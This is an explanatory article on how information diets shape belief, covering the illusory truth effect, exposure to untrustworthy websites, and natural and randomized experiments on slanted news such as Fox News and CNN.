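# How information diets shape belief and values, and whether intelligence protects against poor sources

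## What is an information diet, and what makes a source poor?

An information diet is the mix of sources and content that a person or a learning system takes in over time. A person's diet includes newspapers, television, social media, books and conversation. A language model is a program that learns to predict text, and its diet is the very large collection of writing it learns from. Psychologists, political scientists and economists study how diets shape people's beliefs and values, and computer scientists study what poor text does to models. Both groups ask whether a learner can take in poor material without harm, for instance because it is intelligent or already knows that the source is bad.

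### Three ways a source can be poor

The label "low-quality source" covers three separate faults. An invented town that has just opened a new water plant can illustrate all of them.

A source may state falsehoods. For example, the town's evening paper reports that water from the plant put forty people in hospital, although nobody fell ill.

A source may also practice coverage filtering, which means reporting true facts that help one side and leaving out those that hurt it. The morning paper, whose owner opposed the new plant, accurately reports all three breakdowns in the plant's first year but never mentions that the old plant broke down eleven times the year before. Coverage filtering is one form of slant, a consistent tilt toward one side in what a source reports and the words it uses.

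A source may also be trivial. A local video channel posts thirty accurate, impartial clips about the hat the mayor wore to the opening, and a viewer who watches them all learns nothing about the water.

These faults call for different defences. A reader can expose the evening paper's false report with one telephone call to the hospital. Checking every sentence in the morning paper would reveal no errors, so its readers need a second source to notice what is missing. The video channel's only harm is that it takes up time its viewers could have spent on something better.

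Real material is harder to sort. For Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), professional fact-checkers labelled social media posts one at a time. They called a post misinformation if it stated or clearly implied a verifiably false claim that could cause public harm, and irrelevant if it had nothing to do with public affairs. They needed a third label, "borderline", for posts that feed a misleading story without an outright falsehood. One such post hinted that Jewish and Ukrainian people secretly control the Polish government, which misleads by insinuation rather than by a plain lie or an omission.

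### What a diet might change, and what might protect

Researchers measure at least four outcomes, and a diet can affect one without affecting another. In the invented town, a factual belief is about how often the new plant broke down. An attitude is liking or disliking the mayor who built it. A moral judgement is about whether the council did wrong by building on common land. Reasoning ability is skill at using a table of breakdowns to work out which plant is more reliable.

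A source can change factual beliefs without asserting any facts. *Shifting your opinion makes you change your factual beliefs without evidence* (Orticio and Kidd, 2024) defines an opinion as a subjective, value-based view and a belief as a judgement of how likely a testable statement is to be true. Participants watched a seven-minute video that favourably presented either float therapy (lying in a dark tank of salt water) or a skincare product made from snail slime. The researchers had cut out anything that bore on the statements they planned to test. In the second of two experiments, with 181 participants, average opinion of the topic rose from 49 to 78 on a 100-point scale. Participants also came to believe more strongly in made-up claims about its benefits, and on 22% of trials they wrongly remembered hearing such a claim in the video. Few people held firm views on these topics, so the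 result may not carry over to politics.

Several traits might protect a reader:

- cognitive ability, meaning performance on tests of reasoning, vocabulary or number skill, which is what most people mean by intelligence;
- analytical thinking, the habit of checking a first, intuitive answer, which psychologists usually measure with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems with tempting wrong answers;
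- education;
- knowledge of the subject;
- awareness that the source is bad.

Education, subject knowledge, numeracy and the ability to judge sources often go together, but a well-educated person may know nothing about vaccines, and a reader who knows that a tabloid is unreliable may still be poor at arithmetic. A trait may protect people by keeping them away from poor sources or by helping them disbelieve what they find there. Political knowledge does not seem to keep people away. *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election* (Moore, Dahlke and Hancock, 2023) found that Americans who knew more about politics were more likely to visit at least one untrustworthy site, in both 2016 and 2020. People who follow politics closely read more overall, including some poor sources.

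### Why surveys cannot settle cause

The simplest way to study information diets is to ask people what they read and what they believe, then look for a link, which is usually easy to find. *Untrustworthy Website Exposure and Election Beliefs* (Dahlke and Hancock, 2025) matched the browsing records of 1,194 American adults with their survey answers around the 2020 presidential election. People who had visited untrustworthy sites were 17.3% more likely to believe that the certified winner had not won.

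Sites that alleged fraud may have persuaded their readers, or people who already suspected fraud may have looked for sites that agreed. A third factor, such as strong party loyalty, may also have led people both to suspect fraud and to read the sites. Researchers can adjust only for traits they have measured, such as age and party.

The tendency to choose agreeable sources is called selective exposure. In *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues split it into selective approach, a preference for congenial material, and selective avoidance, a tendency to avoid uncongenial material. They used a language model to classify the articles about election fraud that Americans opened around the 2020 election. Joe Biden's supporters saw an average of 14.3 articles that challenged claims of fraud with evidence, while Donald Trump's supporters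 saw 3.5, although the two groups read similar amounts of news overall. Trump supporters read less about the topic, and they favoured outlets that challenged the claims less often. Because of this selection, a survey of these people would find a strong link between diet and belief even if the articles had not changed anyone's mind.

Random assignment keeps people's preferences from determining what they read. If a coin toss decides who reads an article, the readers and non-readers are alike on average in party, age, suspicion and everything else, measured or not. Any later difference in belief must then come from the article or from chance.

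The two methods can give different results. *"Fake news" may have limited effects beyond increasing beliefs in false claims* drew on three national surveys from 2018 and found that people who visited untrustworthy sites trusted the media less than others did. But when the researchers randomly gave some respondents a false political article and others a harmless story about food, the false article increased belief in its central claim and left trust in the media unchanged. Distrust may therefore lead people to visit such sites.

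Experiments that randomly assign people an article to read also have weaknesses. Reading one article in one sitting is a poor substitute for years of reading, and the participants may not react as the source's regular readers would.

A natural experiment, in which an outside event changes people's information diets for reasons unrelated to their views, can cover longer periods. Suppose a television signal stops at a ridge, so that villages on one side receive a slanted channel for ten years while similar villages on the other side do not. If the two sets of villages held the same opinions beforehand, a later gap in opinion is evidence of the channel's effect. The comparison would fail if the ridge also separated farming country from mining country, because the villages' opinions might then differ for other reasons.

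### Effect size, discernment and response bias

Once a study isolates an effect, readers need to know how big it is. Suppose Maya reads twenty headlines, ten true and ten false, and says which she believes. She then takes one of two lessons in spotting false news and judges a new set of headlines.

| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% − 40% = 40 points |
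| After lesson A | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 60% − 20% = 40 points |
| After lesson B | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 80% − 20% = 60 points |

Discernment is the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Response bias is a general tendency to call claims true, or to call them false, regardless of whether they are. Lesson A changed only Maya's response bias. She now believes fewer headlines, both true and false, and is no better at telling them apart. Lesson B improved her discernment. The two lessons would appear equally effective in a study that used only false headlines, so a result about "belief in misinformation" means little without knowing how belief in true claims changed.

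An effect size (g) makes results measured on different scales comparable. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person's score is from the average. If people who took a lesson average 46 points on discernment, people who did not average 40, and the standard deviation is 30, then g = (46 − 40) / 30 = 0.2. With bell-shaped scores, the average person in the taught group would then do better than about 58% of the untaught group, which is a real gain but too small to notice by talking to one person from each group.

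Brief treatments often have effects of about this size. Lavigne and colleagues gave a short fact-check of Trump's claims about the 2020 election to a randomly chosen part of a national sample of 3,847 Americans. Belief in false statements fell by 0.18 standard deviations (reported as d, a near-identical measure), belief in true ones rose by 0.16, and discernment improved by 0.19. Because the two kinds of belief moved in opposite directions, a general rise in doubt cannot explain the result.

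### How much poor material people see

Web-tracking studies measure information diets without relying on participants' memory. Volunteers let a company log the pages they open, and researchers compare the log with a list of sites that repeatedly publish false claims.

Most of the well-known figures on visits to dubious sites come from the 2016 US election and are now dated. Guess, Nyhan and Reifler (2020) found that Trump supporters were the most likely to visit such sites, often through Facebook. They estimated that 44.3% of American adults visited at least one. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) point out in their review, *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, that these sites accounted for only 5.9% of visits to news sites. They also cite an estimate that fake news sites make up 0.1% of Americans' media diet when television is counted along with online content.

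Average exposure to fake news hides large differences between people. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to voter records and estimated what appeared in each person's feed. Fake news sources supplied 5.0% of all the political links the panel received, but 80% of those fake news links went to 1% of the panel. Excluding extreme accounts, fake news made up 1.18% of the average member's political links. The heaviest consumers also received far more political content overall, with a median of almost 4,700 political links a day, compared with 49 for the whole panel.

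Exposure to political media is normally somewhat concentrated among a few people, but exposure to fake news is more so. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* found that 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of exposures to posts from Russian influence accounts, compared with 24% for domestic news media and 37% for politicians. Much of this exposure looks deliberate. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* found that people who searched for an unreliable site by name went on to visit one about 90% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% of the time after other searches.

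Exposure to these sites fell between 2016 and 2020. Moore and colleagues repeated the 2016 analysis for the 2020 election with a list more than three times as long, and still found that only 26.2% of adults had visited an untrustworthy site. Those who did averaged 22.8 visits, down from 32.1 in 2016. The total was still large. Stanford's *The 2020 election saw fewer people clicking on misinformation websites* puts it at 1.5 billion visits by nearly 68 million people.

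The evidence for 2024 is thinner. A preprint, *Exposure to (AI-Generated) Untrustworthy Websites in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, followed 1,069 adults. The share who visited such sites fell again, but those who visited went more often, so exposure became more concentrated. Sites filled with AI-generated text reached more people than before but were still a small part of the total. The abstract doesn't give the overall share, but Bruns (2026), in *Trends in the Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites*, reports a figure of about 16% from a conference talk by Ross Dahlke on what appears to be the same project. In Verasight's *A slim majority think more Americans visited untrustworthy sites* (2025), however, 56% of respondents thought exposure had risen since 2020, and 8% thought it had fallen.

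Social media posts give a much less comfortable picture. Science Feedback and its partners collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Fact-checkers judged a random sample in which widely viewed posts had a higher chance of selection. They calculated prevalence as

false posts ÷ (false + credible + unverifiable posts) × 100.

The result was 25% on TikTok, 15% on Facebook, 12% on YouTube, 11% on X/Twitter, 8% on Instagram and 1% on LinkedIn. Including borderline and abusive posts raised TikTok's figure to 43%.

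These numbers do not contradict the web-tracking results, because they cover only posts on five topics that attract falsehood (the war in Ukraine, climate, health, migration and national politics). The formula leaves out the sport, music and jokes that fill most feeds. Half of the search terms were ambiguous or typical of misleading claims, such as "climate scam", which probably pushes the share up. The numbers therefore do not mean that a quarter of what TikTok users see is false. But a user who gets most of her health information there has a much worse diet on that subject than any count of website visits would show.

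Budak and colleagues note that site lists overcount false articles because untrustworthy sites also publish accurate ones, and undercount them because trustworthy sites sometimes publish false ones. The lists aren't designed to count coverage filtering or trivia, so low exposure to untrustworthy sites does not amount to a good diet. They also record only visits, so they miss a headline that someone scrolls past five times without clicking. That omission matters if the illusory truth effect, the tendency to judge a repeated statement truer than a new one, applies to headlines.

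## Does hearing a false claim repeatedly make it seem true?

People tend to judge a false claim truer if they have seen or heard it before. The average shift is small, and even smaller for news headlines, but knowing the right answer does not reliably prevent it. Psychologists have measured this illusory truth effect since the 1970s, nearly always with some version of the same experiment.

### The standard experiment

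Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave people 60 plausible statements on subjects such as politics, sports and the arts, and asked whether each was true and how sure they felt. Few college students would have known the answers. One true statement was that lithium is the lightest metal, and one false one was that the capybara is the largest marsupial (it is a rodent). Participants gave ratings three times, two weeks apart, and some statements appeared every time. They rated the repeated statements as truer over time, whether those statements were true or false, but their ratings of the unrepeated ones did not change.

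Most later experiments have three steps:

1. Exposure. Participants read a list of statements, often while doing something that has nothing to do with truth, such as rating how interesting each one is.
2. Delay. They wait for a few minutes, a week or sometimes longer.
3. Truth rating. They judge a longer list that mixes the old statements with new ones, often on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true).

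The effect of repetition is the average rating of the repeated statements minus the average rating of the new ones. Researchers swap the lists between participants, so that a statement one person has seen before is new to another. Otherwise, the repeated statements could get higher ratings just because they happened to sound more plausible.

### How large is the effect?

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They excluded experiments that showed a statement several times before the test, so their estimate is for a single earlier exposure. The average effect of repetition on truth ratings was g = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.30 to 0.44. If ratings followed a bell curve, the average rating of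 repeated statements would be higher than about 64% of people's ratings of new ones.

That figure already includes a correction for missing studies. Small studies give noisy results, so their estimates should scatter on both sides of the true value. But in this field, few small studies report weak or negative results, as would be expected if researchers and journals had left disappointing results unpublished. An earlier review had found that 96% of studies reported a statistically significant effect. Ye and colleagues therefore estimated the effect that a very precise study would find, which lowered the average.

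The correction is less accurate when studies differ from one another as much as these do. Many papers also left out numbers needed to calculate g, and different ways of estimating them gave averages from 0.35 to 0.44. Selective publication alone is very unlikely to have produced the effect, but the estimate of its size is not precise to two decimal places.

Some of the variation between studies follows a pattern:

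| Condition in Ye and colleagues' analysis | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 |
| First exposure: reading or listening passively | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| First exposure: an unrelated task | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
| First exposure: judging whether the statement is true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| Truth rating straight after exposure | 0.46 | 0.35 to 0.56 |
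| Truth rating more than a week later | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.44 |

The effect for headlines is less than half the effect for plain statements, and the interval only just excludes zero. Trivia experiments use statements that people find hard to judge, whereas many headline experiments use real or fake news that readers can often tell apart without relying on familiarity. The look of a social media post may also make readers more cautious. But people scrolling through a feed usually read passively, and passive reading is associated with a large effect. Experiments that ask participants to study headlines one by one may not reproduce passive reading well.

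*Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (Lesche and Stump, 2026) combines publicly available raw data from 59 studies. On rating scales converted to run from 0 to 1, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.08, a little under half a point on a six-point scale. In experiments that allowed only the answers "true" and "false", the paper's model implies that a typical person calls a typical statement true about 51% of the time when it is new and about 66% when it is repeated. A small shift in belief has a larger effect on answers when people are unsure and must choose between two options.

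Susceptibility varied a lot between people, with a standard deviation of 0.10 on the rating scales, larger than the average effect. If susceptibility follows a bell curve, roughly one person in five shows no effect or a slight tendency to doubt familiar claims. Researchers have not found a trait that reliably identifies these people, and cognitive ability does not seem to do so.

### Which repetitions add most?

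People can see or hear a political slogan or an advertisement dozens of times. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021), participants saw trivia statements up to 27 times in a session of about an hour. A week later, 57 of them rated the truth of the same statements, mixed with new ones, on a six-point scale.

| Times seen a week earlier | Average truth rating | Gain over the previous row |
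|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 | – |
| 1 | 4.26 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 4.78 | 0.52 |
| 18 | 4.72 | −0.06 |
| 27 | 4.87 | 0.15 |

The first exposure produced half of the total increase in perceived truth. The next eight together added slightly less than the first, and the 18 after that made no statistically detectable difference. In a companion experiment with up to nine exposures, truth ratings followed a similar pattern, rising from 3.76 for new statements to 4.27 after one exposure and 4.69 after nine.

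Hassan and Barber describe the relationship as logarithmic, meaning each repetition adds less than the one before but the total never stops rising. Their data fit a logarithm better than a straight line, the only alternative they tested. The real curve may well flatten faster than a logarithm. If the first exposure adds 0.62 points, a logarithmic curve would add almost three points by the 27th, but the observed total was 1.23.

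All the statements in these experiments were true, because the researchers did not want to teach anyone a falsehood. They relied on earlier findings that repetition increases belief in unfamiliar statements equally, whether they are true or false. Ye and colleagues' results are consistent with those findings, with an effect of 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

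Hearing a claim 27 times in an hour is also unlike ordinary life. Hasher and colleagues used more realistic gaps of two weeks, and truth ratings still rose. Hassan and Barber describe another experiment with six sessions, in which ratings rose clearly at the second session but later increases were too small to detect individually. Spacing out the repetitions does not seem to remove the effect, and the early ones again produce most of the increase.

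Repetition can also make people suspicious. In another experiment that Hassan and Barber describe, people read a newspaper interview in which the claim that microcredit had reduced poverty appeared up to seven times. Repetition made the claim seem truer, but it also made readers suspect that the speaker was trying to persuade them, and that suspicion lowered their belief. A claim that appears in many unconnected places may not arouse the same suspicion.

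### Does knowing the right answer help?

*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) found that repetition raised truth ratings even for statements that participants knew enough to identify as false. Participants had the right answer in memory but did not always use it. Researchers had long assumed that repetition could only sway people who did not know the answer, so that nobody who knew the Pacific was the largest ocean would come to think it was the Atlantic after reading so twice.

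Encouraging people to try harder may not be enough to stop repetition from making false claims seem true. In *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect*, a study held in Vanderbilt University's repository, a motivational cue did not change this effect, even when participants had relevant knowledge.

Knowledge seems to help people who use it when they first encounter a claim. The evidence includes Ye and colleagues' figure of 0.10 for people who judged truth at first exposure, and an experiment cited by Hassan and Barber in which participants who fact-checked statements on first reading showed a weaker effect if they knew enough to check them. The benefit may be short-lived, since Ye and colleagues report that it mostly disappears after about two days. A clear sign on first reading that a claim is false can also weaken the effect.

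Comparing people of different ages is a rough way to test whether knowing more is enough by itself to protect against the effect of repetition. Brashier (2018) suggested that older adults' accumulated knowledge may protect them. In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, however, the effect grew with age. That experiment had only 51 participants, all between 20 and 55, so it provides little evidence about the elderly.

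A firm opinion might protect people where bare knowledge does not. Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, recruited Americans online and analysed those who accepted climate science. The participants read some claims that a climate scientist would make and some that a climate sceptic would make, waited 15 minutes, and rated a mixture of old and new claims. The second and larger experiment, with 110 such people, gave these averages on a six-point scale:

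| | New | Seen once before |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in line with climate science | 3.70 | 4.56 |
| Climate-sceptical claims | 3.18 | 3.78 |

Participants rated the scientists' claims higher than the sceptical ones, so their views did matter. But a single exposure raised ratings of both kinds of claim by similar amounts. Even among the 36 people most alarmed about climate change, it raised ratings of sceptical claims from 2.97 to 3.50. The experiment used only four sceptical claims, so different wording could change the exact figures.

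When people hear claims from both sides equally often, they still rate the scientists' claims as truer. When they hear only the sceptical claims repeated, that difference disappears, and participants rated familiar sceptical claims at 3.78 and new scientific ones at 3.70. Repetition therefore does the most harm to people's ability to tell true claims from false ones when they hear the false claims more often than the competing true ones.

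### Why repetition works

The most common explanation is ease of processing, which psychologists call fluency. A sentence is easier to take in the second time. People notice the ease but not its cause, and they treat it as a sign of truth. They also rate statements as truer when the font is readable or the speaker is easy to understand. Ye and colleagues cite research in which the effect reversed after participants learned to associate ease with falsehood, which suggests that people learn the link between ease and truth from experience and can unlearn it.

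Another explanation, the referential theory, is that people judge a statement true when the ideas in it fit together in memory. Few people connect giraffes with the number 425, for example, but someone who reads that a giraffe's pregnancy lasts 425 days forms a link between the two. When they read the statement again, it fits with what they already remember.

The explanations are compatible, because well-linked ideas are also easier to process, but contradictions help to separate them. If only ease of processing mattered, reading a statement should also make its contradiction seem truer, since the contradiction mentions the same things. *Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people responded faster to contradictions of statements they had read than to entirely new statements, which suggests that the contradictions were easier to process.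 Yet people rated the contradictions as less true. Ease of processing cannot explain that result, but memory of the original statements can.

### When is it sensible to trust repetition?

Relying on familiarity can be reasonable. Mikell and Powell point out that a familiar claim is usually one that somebody has made, and that people mostly try to say true things. A person who cannot check a claim may therefore do well to favor what she has heard before.

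Suppose a resident of the invented town with the new water plant hears 100 claims repeatedly in a year, 80 of them true, and another 100 only once, 60 of them true. Familiarity is then a useful clue to whether a claim is true. The evening paper then starts reprinting its false hospital story and others like it every week, until only 40 of her 100 familiar claims are true. If she keeps trusting familiar claims more than new ones, the same rule that helped her before will, on this worse information diet, leave her less accurate than if she ignored familiarity.

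The rule also fails when the repetitions are not independent. Ten neighbours who each saw an ambulance at the plant are better evidence than one, but if all ten shared the same article, they make the claim just as familiar without adding to the article's evidence. Advertisers and political campaigns can pay to repeat a claim whether or not it is true, and Bell and colleagues (2025) describe online advertising as a significant challenge for people trying to judge what is true.

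To correct for the effect of repetition, a reader would have to remember why a statement feels familiar. Lesche and Stump suggest that people can often remember this a few minutes after reading a statement but forget it after a week. The Debrief's *Repetition Creates False Memories* reports research in which people wrongly remembered having known repeated information before the experiment began. People also tend to underestimate how much repetition affects their own judgements of truth, according to Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025).

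### From a higher rating to a belief

Repetition can raise a claim's truth rating and still leave it low. In the first of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, repetition raised the truth rating of sceptical claims from 2.88 to 3.37, which is still on the "false" side of the scale. Many participants had become less sure the claims were false without coming to think they were true.

The evidence is mixed on whether repetition makes very implausible claims seem truer. Ye and colleagues list extremely implausible statements among the cases where repetition has not reliably had this effect. Hassan and Barber, however, cite an experiment in which repetition raised truth ratings even for the statement that the earth is a perfect square, and Udry and Barber (2024), in *The illusory truth effect*, also conclude that repetition can make implausible claims seem truer. Ratings of such statements start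 near the bottom of the scale, where a small rise is hard to detect and leaves almost everyone disbelieving them. The rise may still matter, because repetition also makes people more willing to share a headline.

Mikell and Powell argue that even a large rise in truth ratings would not prove a change of belief. A person might rate a statement higher only because it feels familiar at that moment. A real belief would also affect what she thinks about other things. For example, if she believes that no American astronaut has died since the Challenger disaster in 1986, she should doubt that the space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas in 2003.

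One study used 24 pairs of statements. The first statement in each pair was false and implied either that the second was true or that it was false. Participants read some of the first statements and later rated how true the second ones were, without having seen them before. Familiarity with the topic could explain higher ratings for the second statements, but it could not easily explain lower ratings for those that the false claims contradicted.

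Ratings moved in the implied direction in all three experiments, although participants knew that some of what they read was false. For example, reading the false astronaut claim should make people less inclined to accept the true statement about Columbia, and on average such pairs showed this effect. In the first experiment, reading a false statement in a true/false quiz shifted judgements of its implications about half as far as being told the statement was a fact (0.17 against 0.35 on the statistical model's scale), though both estimates are rough.

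In the third experiment, which had the strictest controls, the researchers reminded participants throughout that statements could be false and checked that they had understood. The effect was also smallest in this experiment, at 0.14, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.27. When the researchers reduced the six-point answers to "true" or "false", the interval included zero. Incidental reading probably does increase real belief, but only slightly, and because participants read and judged the statements in a single sitting, these experiments can't show how long the increase lasts.

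## Does a diet of slanted news change what people believe?

Slanted news changes votes and factual beliefs, usually by a few percentage points. The effects are clearest when people's news diets change a lot, such as when a new television channel arrives or researchers pay viewers to switch. Smaller changes, such as reordering the posts in a social media feed, have often had no effect on political views. Most of this evidence comes from people's ordinary viewing and browsing over weeks or years, so it reflects real news diets better than experiments in which people spend an hour rating trivia statements.

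### Fox News reaches some towns before others

Fox News, a conservative American cable channel, began broadcasting in October 1996. Cable companies had room for a limited number of channels and negotiated with Fox separately, so neighbouring towns often received it years apart. AT&T Broadband had taken over a firm that signed early, and by November 2000 it offered Fox in 32.5% of its towns. Adelphia, which signed late, offered it in 7.5%.

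DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, treated differences in which towns had Fox News as a natural experiment. They compared how votes changed between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections in 9,256 towns, about a fifth of which had Fox by 2000. The Republican share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns with Fox. That came to about 200,000 votes nationwide, which was probably enough to decide an election as close as the one in 2000.

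DellaVigna and Kaplan looked for signs that Fox had gone first to towns that were already turning conservative, and found none. After adjusting for geography and the size of the cable system, they found that the towns that received Fox had not voted more Republican than other towns in 1996. Nor had they moved toward the Republicans between 1988 and 1996, before Fox could have had any influence.

Fox also raised the Republican vote share in Senate races by 0.7 points, even though it did not cover most of them directly. That suggests a general shift to the right, not just support for George W. Bush. But part of the effect came from turnout. Fox seems to have brought more conservatives to the polls in Democratic-leaning districts, which can raise the Republican share without changing anyone's beliefs.

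One explanation for the effect is that viewers were still learning how slanted Fox was. A new viewer may take favourable coverage of Bush as a sign that he is a good candidate, and only later realise that Fox covers most Republicans favourably. If so, the effect should have shrunk as viewers got to know the channel, but it had not by 2004.

Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40% of the towns the earlier study counted as having no Fox on cable actually had it. They redid the comparison with better records from Nielsen, an audience-measurement company, and got an effect of 0.26 to 0.36 points.

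By 2008 almost every cable system carried Fox, so researchers could no longer compare towns with and without it. Martin and Yurukoglu used the channel's number instead. People watch a channel more when it is number 25 than when it is number 65, and the number depended largely on which slots were free when the channel joined. They checked that Fox did not have lower numbers in places likely to vote Republican. A low number on the local cable system also did not predict how much satellite subscribers nearby watched Fox, as it would have if low numbers went to places where Fox was popular. (Satellite subscribers everywhere see the same channel numbers.)

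A typical difference in channel number (one standard deviation) raised Fox viewing by an average of 2.5 minutes a week, which increased the Republican vote share by 0.3 points among the viewers it affected. Because the 2.5 minutes is an average, most homes may have watched no more than before while a few watched far more. The same extra time on MSNBC, which moved to the left after 2006, had no clear effect, although the estimate was imprecise.

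Martin and Yurukoglu also estimated how far the Republican vote share would have fallen if Fox had disappeared from cable. Their estimate rose from 0.46 points in 2000 to 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008, because the channel gained viewers and moved further right. These figures are less certain than the 0.3-point estimate because they come from a model in which viewers drift toward the politics of what they watch and then choose to watch more of it. *From viewers to voters* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2024) applied the channel-number method to later elections and found that the effect grew steadily from 2004 to 2016 and then levelled off.

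### How many people does a slanted source convince?

A half-point rise in a town's Republican vote could come from a weak message that reached everyone or a strong one that reached very few. The persuasion rate tells these apart. It is the share of people whom a message convinces, out of those who received it and did not already agree. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, give the formula:

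persuasion rate = 100 × (difference in outcome ÷ difference in exposure) × 1 ÷ (1 − share already convinced)

The differences are between a group that had access to the message and a similar group that did not.

In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's example, a campaign posts reminders to vote, and turnout rises by one percentage point. Only 10% of the group received a reminder, and 80% would have voted anyway, so the rate is

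100 × (0.01 ÷ 0.10) × 1 ÷ (1 − 0.80) = 50%.

Out of 1,000 people, 100 received the reminder. Eighty of them would have voted anyway, and 10 of the remaining 20 voted because of it. The reminder added only 10 votes among the 1,000 people, but it persuaded half of those it could have persuaded.

The calculation for Fox needs an adjustment because a party's vote share leaves out people who didn't vote. In DellaVigna and Kaplan's data, the adjustment multiplies the ratio of the two differences by 1.024. They compared towns in two ways and used two definitions of a viewer. The broad definition covers anyone who reported watching Fox in the past week, and the strict one covers only people whose viewing diary showed at least half an hour of Fox.

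| Towns compared within the same | Rise in Republican share | Extra viewers, broad definition | Persuasion rate | Extra viewers, strict definition | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional district | 0.42 points | 12.7 points | 3.4% | 3.7 points | 11.6% |
| County | 0.69 points | 8.6 points | 8.3% | 2.5 points | 28.3% |

The same channel therefore convinced between 3% and 28% of the viewers who were not already voting Republican. The strict definition gives higher rates because it divides the same number of votes by fewer people, so a persuasion rate is hard to interpret without knowing who counted as exposed.

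Other studies gave rates within this range or a little below it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow put the persuasion rate at 7.7% for NTV, an independent Russian channel that opposed Vladimir Putin's side in the 1999 election. They also compared newspaper endorsements of Al Gore in 2000. The *New York Times* endorsement, which its readers could have predicted, raised support for him from 75.0% to 75.5%, a rate of 2.0%. A surprising endorsement by a Denver newspaper raised it from 52.0% to 55.1%, a rate of 6.5%.

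A newspaper experiment shows that a high persuasion rate may not be caused by slant. In 2005, Gerber, Karlan and Bergan randomly gave some households in the Washington area free subscriptions to the left-leaning *Washington Post* and others to the right-leaning *Washington Times*. The *Post* raised the Democratic share of recipients' votes for governor of Virginia. DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated a persuasion rate of 10.9% for it, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow later calculated 19.5%. But the *Times* also seemed to raise the Democratic share, though this could be due to chance. Both groups may have been responding to the news itself, which was bad for Republicans that autumn.

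A persuasion rate also describes only the people who start watching. Suppose a cable company in the invented town adds a slanted channel. Of 100 residents who disagree with its slant, 10 start to watch, and 2 of those 10 change their vote, a rate of 20%. Nobody knows how the other 90 would have reacted, since they never watched. If all 100 had watched, the channel might have convinced as few as 2 or as many as 92.

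Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, applied this reasoning to the Fox data and found that the average persuasion rate for the whole population could lie anywhere between 1% and 99%. For people who watched Fox only because their cable company carried it, the rate was at least 12% or at least 37%, depending on how the towns were compared. The abstract of the published version adds that the usual formula often overestimates the rate. The Fox studies are good evidence that the channel persuaded some of its new viewers, but they don't show how it would affect people who don't want to watch it.

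### Two hosts on the same channel

Votes depend on values as well as facts. The early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers an unusual chance to study a factual belief about how dangerous the virus was. Tucker Carlson and Sean Hannity presented the two most popular opinion programmes on Fox. In February 2020 Carlson warned his viewers that the virus was a serious threat, while Hannity played it down.

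Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Opinions as Facts*, surveyed Fox viewers and found that Hannity's audience took precautions against COVID-19 later than Carlson's. Places where more people watched Hannity relative to Carlson also had more cases and deaths in the first weeks. The two audiences might have differed in other ways, so the researchers also used differences in viewing that came from when local people usually watch television. More people see Hannity in places where people tend to watch during his time slot, whatever they think about disease.

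Both audiences had chosen Fox, a conservative channel, so comparing the two programmes removes much of the usual difficulty of separating a programme's effect from existing differences between audiences. The local comparison is weaker evidence than random assignment would give, because the places could still differ in ways that affect how a virus spreads. But the survey and the case counts both suggest that what viewers heard affected what they did.

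### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla used random assignment to test the effect of changing people's news diet in *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025). The participants were 763 regular Fox viewers who were willing to switch to CNN, whose coverage is to the left of Fox's. At recruitment, they watched about 14 hours of Fox a week and less than half an hour of CNN a month, and 92% called themselves Republicans, according to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022).

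In September 2020 the researchers paid a randomly chosen group of just over 300 people $15 an hour to watch CNN instead of Fox, and quizzed them to check that they did. The group watched about 25 hours of CNN over the month. The other participants kept to their usual viewing.

Committed Republicans who switched to CNN accepted some of what they heard, although many theories of persuasion predict that they would dismiss all of it. According to the 2022 working paper, people who switched were 5 percentage points more likely than the rest to believe that some people suffer from long COVID, 6 points more likely to believe that many other countries had controlled the virus better than the United States, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They were also 11 points less likely to think the president should prioritize containing violent protesters over the virus. Their opinion of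 Donald Trump fell slightly.

Shifts of this size leave most people's answers unchanged, and the participants remained strongly Republican as a group. When the payments stopped, most of them switched back from CNN to Fox. When the researchers surveyed them again about two months later, most of the effects had faded.

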